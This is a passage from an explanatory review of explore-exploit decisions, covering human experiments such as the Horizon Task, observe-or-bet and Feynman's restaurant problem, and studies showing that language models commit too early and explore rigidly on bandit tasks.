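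Another way to check is to repeat a game exactly, as in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026). A person who follows a hidden rule based on the payouts should make the same choice both times. Luo and colleagues report that in this kind of experiment, some of the variability recurred but a substantial part did not.

Other experiments suggest that directed and random exploration have different causes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (2017), magnetic stimulation of one area at the front of the brain reduced directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020) links directed exploration to how strongly people prefer earlier rewards over later ones.

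### Rules that fit and rules that don't

People's first free choices show that the standard forms of Thompson sampling and UCB1 don't fully describe what they do. The dictated choices provide the same kind of information in long and short games, so both methods would treat the two alike. Min and colleagues' version of Thompson sampling, which takes the number of remaining rounds into account, would treat them differently. Suppose someone has seen two payouts from each machine, one machine is 8 points behind, and the prior is flat. The three rules would choose the machine that is behind with the following probabilities.

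| | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 16% | 16% |
| Thompson sampling that counts the rounds | 0% | 12% |

The last rule explains why people choose more randomly in longer games, but not why they are still somewhat random with one choice left. It also has no information bonus, so when the two averages are equal, it picks the less familiar machine only half the time. The knowledge gradient gives information more value when more rounds are left, but it makes no random choices. People's behaviour resembles a mixture of the two rules.

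That resemblance doesn't show that people calculate the value of information. Someone who has learned to try the less familiar machine when there is time could make the same choices. Comparing one free choice with six also can't show whether the bonus grows in proportion to the rounds left.

The Horizon Task also doesn't test information-only actions, because either machine could be the better one. The evidence that people choose such actions comes from the observe-or-bet task. Even in that task, someone may observe without working out what the information is worth, as the useless observations in the game with two equal doors suggest.

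How someone explores in one task also does little to predict how they explore in another. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people five exploration tasks, including observe-or-bet but not the Horizon Task. How often people observed had no significant correlation with any other measure of exploration, and further tests indicated that any correlation was below 0.2. But when 254 of them repeated the tasks a month later, the correlation between their two observe-or-bet results was 0.54, so people's habits within this task are fairly stable.

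### Counting the nights

People also adjust to the horizon when they have many options. In *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) asked 2,520 people to choose where to eat on each of 7, 14 or 28 nights. One visit revealed a restaurant's fixed quality, and the goal was to get the highest total quality over all the nights.

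The physicist Richard Feynman solved this problem in handwritten notes in the 1970s. If a restaurant's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a diner with n nights left should try new restaurants until one is better than √n/(√n + 1), and then keep returning to it. The formula is the same as the cutoff for the gambler with unlimited slot machines, except that n now falls by one each night. The cutoff is 0.84 with 28 nights left, 0.73 with seven and 0.5 on the last night.

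People's cutoffs fell linearly as the proportion of nights left shrank, whereas the optimal cutoff falls slowly at first and quickly near the end. The optimal cutoff also depends only on the number of nights left, so it is the same with seven nights left in a 7-night stay as in a 28-night one. In the first few nights, people explored more than the linear pattern predicts. Their scores were still close to the best possible, and this was not the result of practice, because each person played only once. The experiment shows that people respond to the horizon, but not that they will take an action only for its information, because every new restaurant might also have been the best.

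### Language models

Early tests of language models found little sign of the same adjustment. In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025), models explored less of their environment when they had to plan over longer horizons, although models that reasoned better also explored better. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared models with people in a game where players combine known elements to create new ones, and attributed the models' difficulties to deciding too quickly.

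Models still committed too early in tests from 2026. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language-model agent chose which of two peers to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds. In most of the 30 runs, the agent settled on one peer, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and kept choosing it. A UCB method tried both peers and then mostly chose the better one.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested language models on two-armed bandits and found that they learned slowly from outcomes and made nearly the same choice every time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, changed how the behaviour looked but not the underlying strategy. In one of the two problems, both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, so a model lost nothing by sticking to either. The other problem, where one arm gave a reward 75%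 of the time and the other 25%, is better evidence that rigidity can reduce reward.

This behaviour resembles that of the greedy rule, which can also settle on a worse action and never leave it. But the greedy rule picks the action with the highest average reward so far, whereas a slow learner may just repeat its earlier choice. Counting how often a model picks each option isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

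*Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple explore-then-exploit strategies beat the language models it tested on every task, however many interactions were allowed. In a search for the highest point on a curve, models often found a lower peak and spent most of their remaining tries near it. The detailed analysis used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, so it is weak evidence about how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

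Training can lower a language model's average regret without teaching it when to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit problems, either by having them imitate a method such as UCB or by rewarding good choices. Both improved performance, and the models trained by reward also did well in runs six times as long as those in training. But training also biased the models towards exploitation.

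*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used the Horizon Task to test Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It checked how well Centaur predicted human choices and had Centaur play the task itself. The second test is necessary because a model can predict a person's next choice from the earlier ones without playing as people do. The paper concludes that Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

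The tests with two arms or two peers don't show whether a language model would choose an information-only action, because every option in them might be the best. Small neural networks can learn to choose such an action. Yiu and colleagues trained five of them on 500,000 games of observe-or-bet, rewarding them only for the coins they won. The networks learned to observe exactly once, in the first round, and to bet afterward. Training reinforced the observation because it raised their total winnings, although the networks had no formula for the value of information.

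Another approach, used in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), is to give a language model the current beliefs and a possible action, and ask it to estimate the information gain in bits. The prompt includes a reminder that an action can be informative even if it isn't the best one. A program that uses these estimates could therefore value the hint for what it reveals. But, like standard IDS, it would still need to account for the horizon separately.
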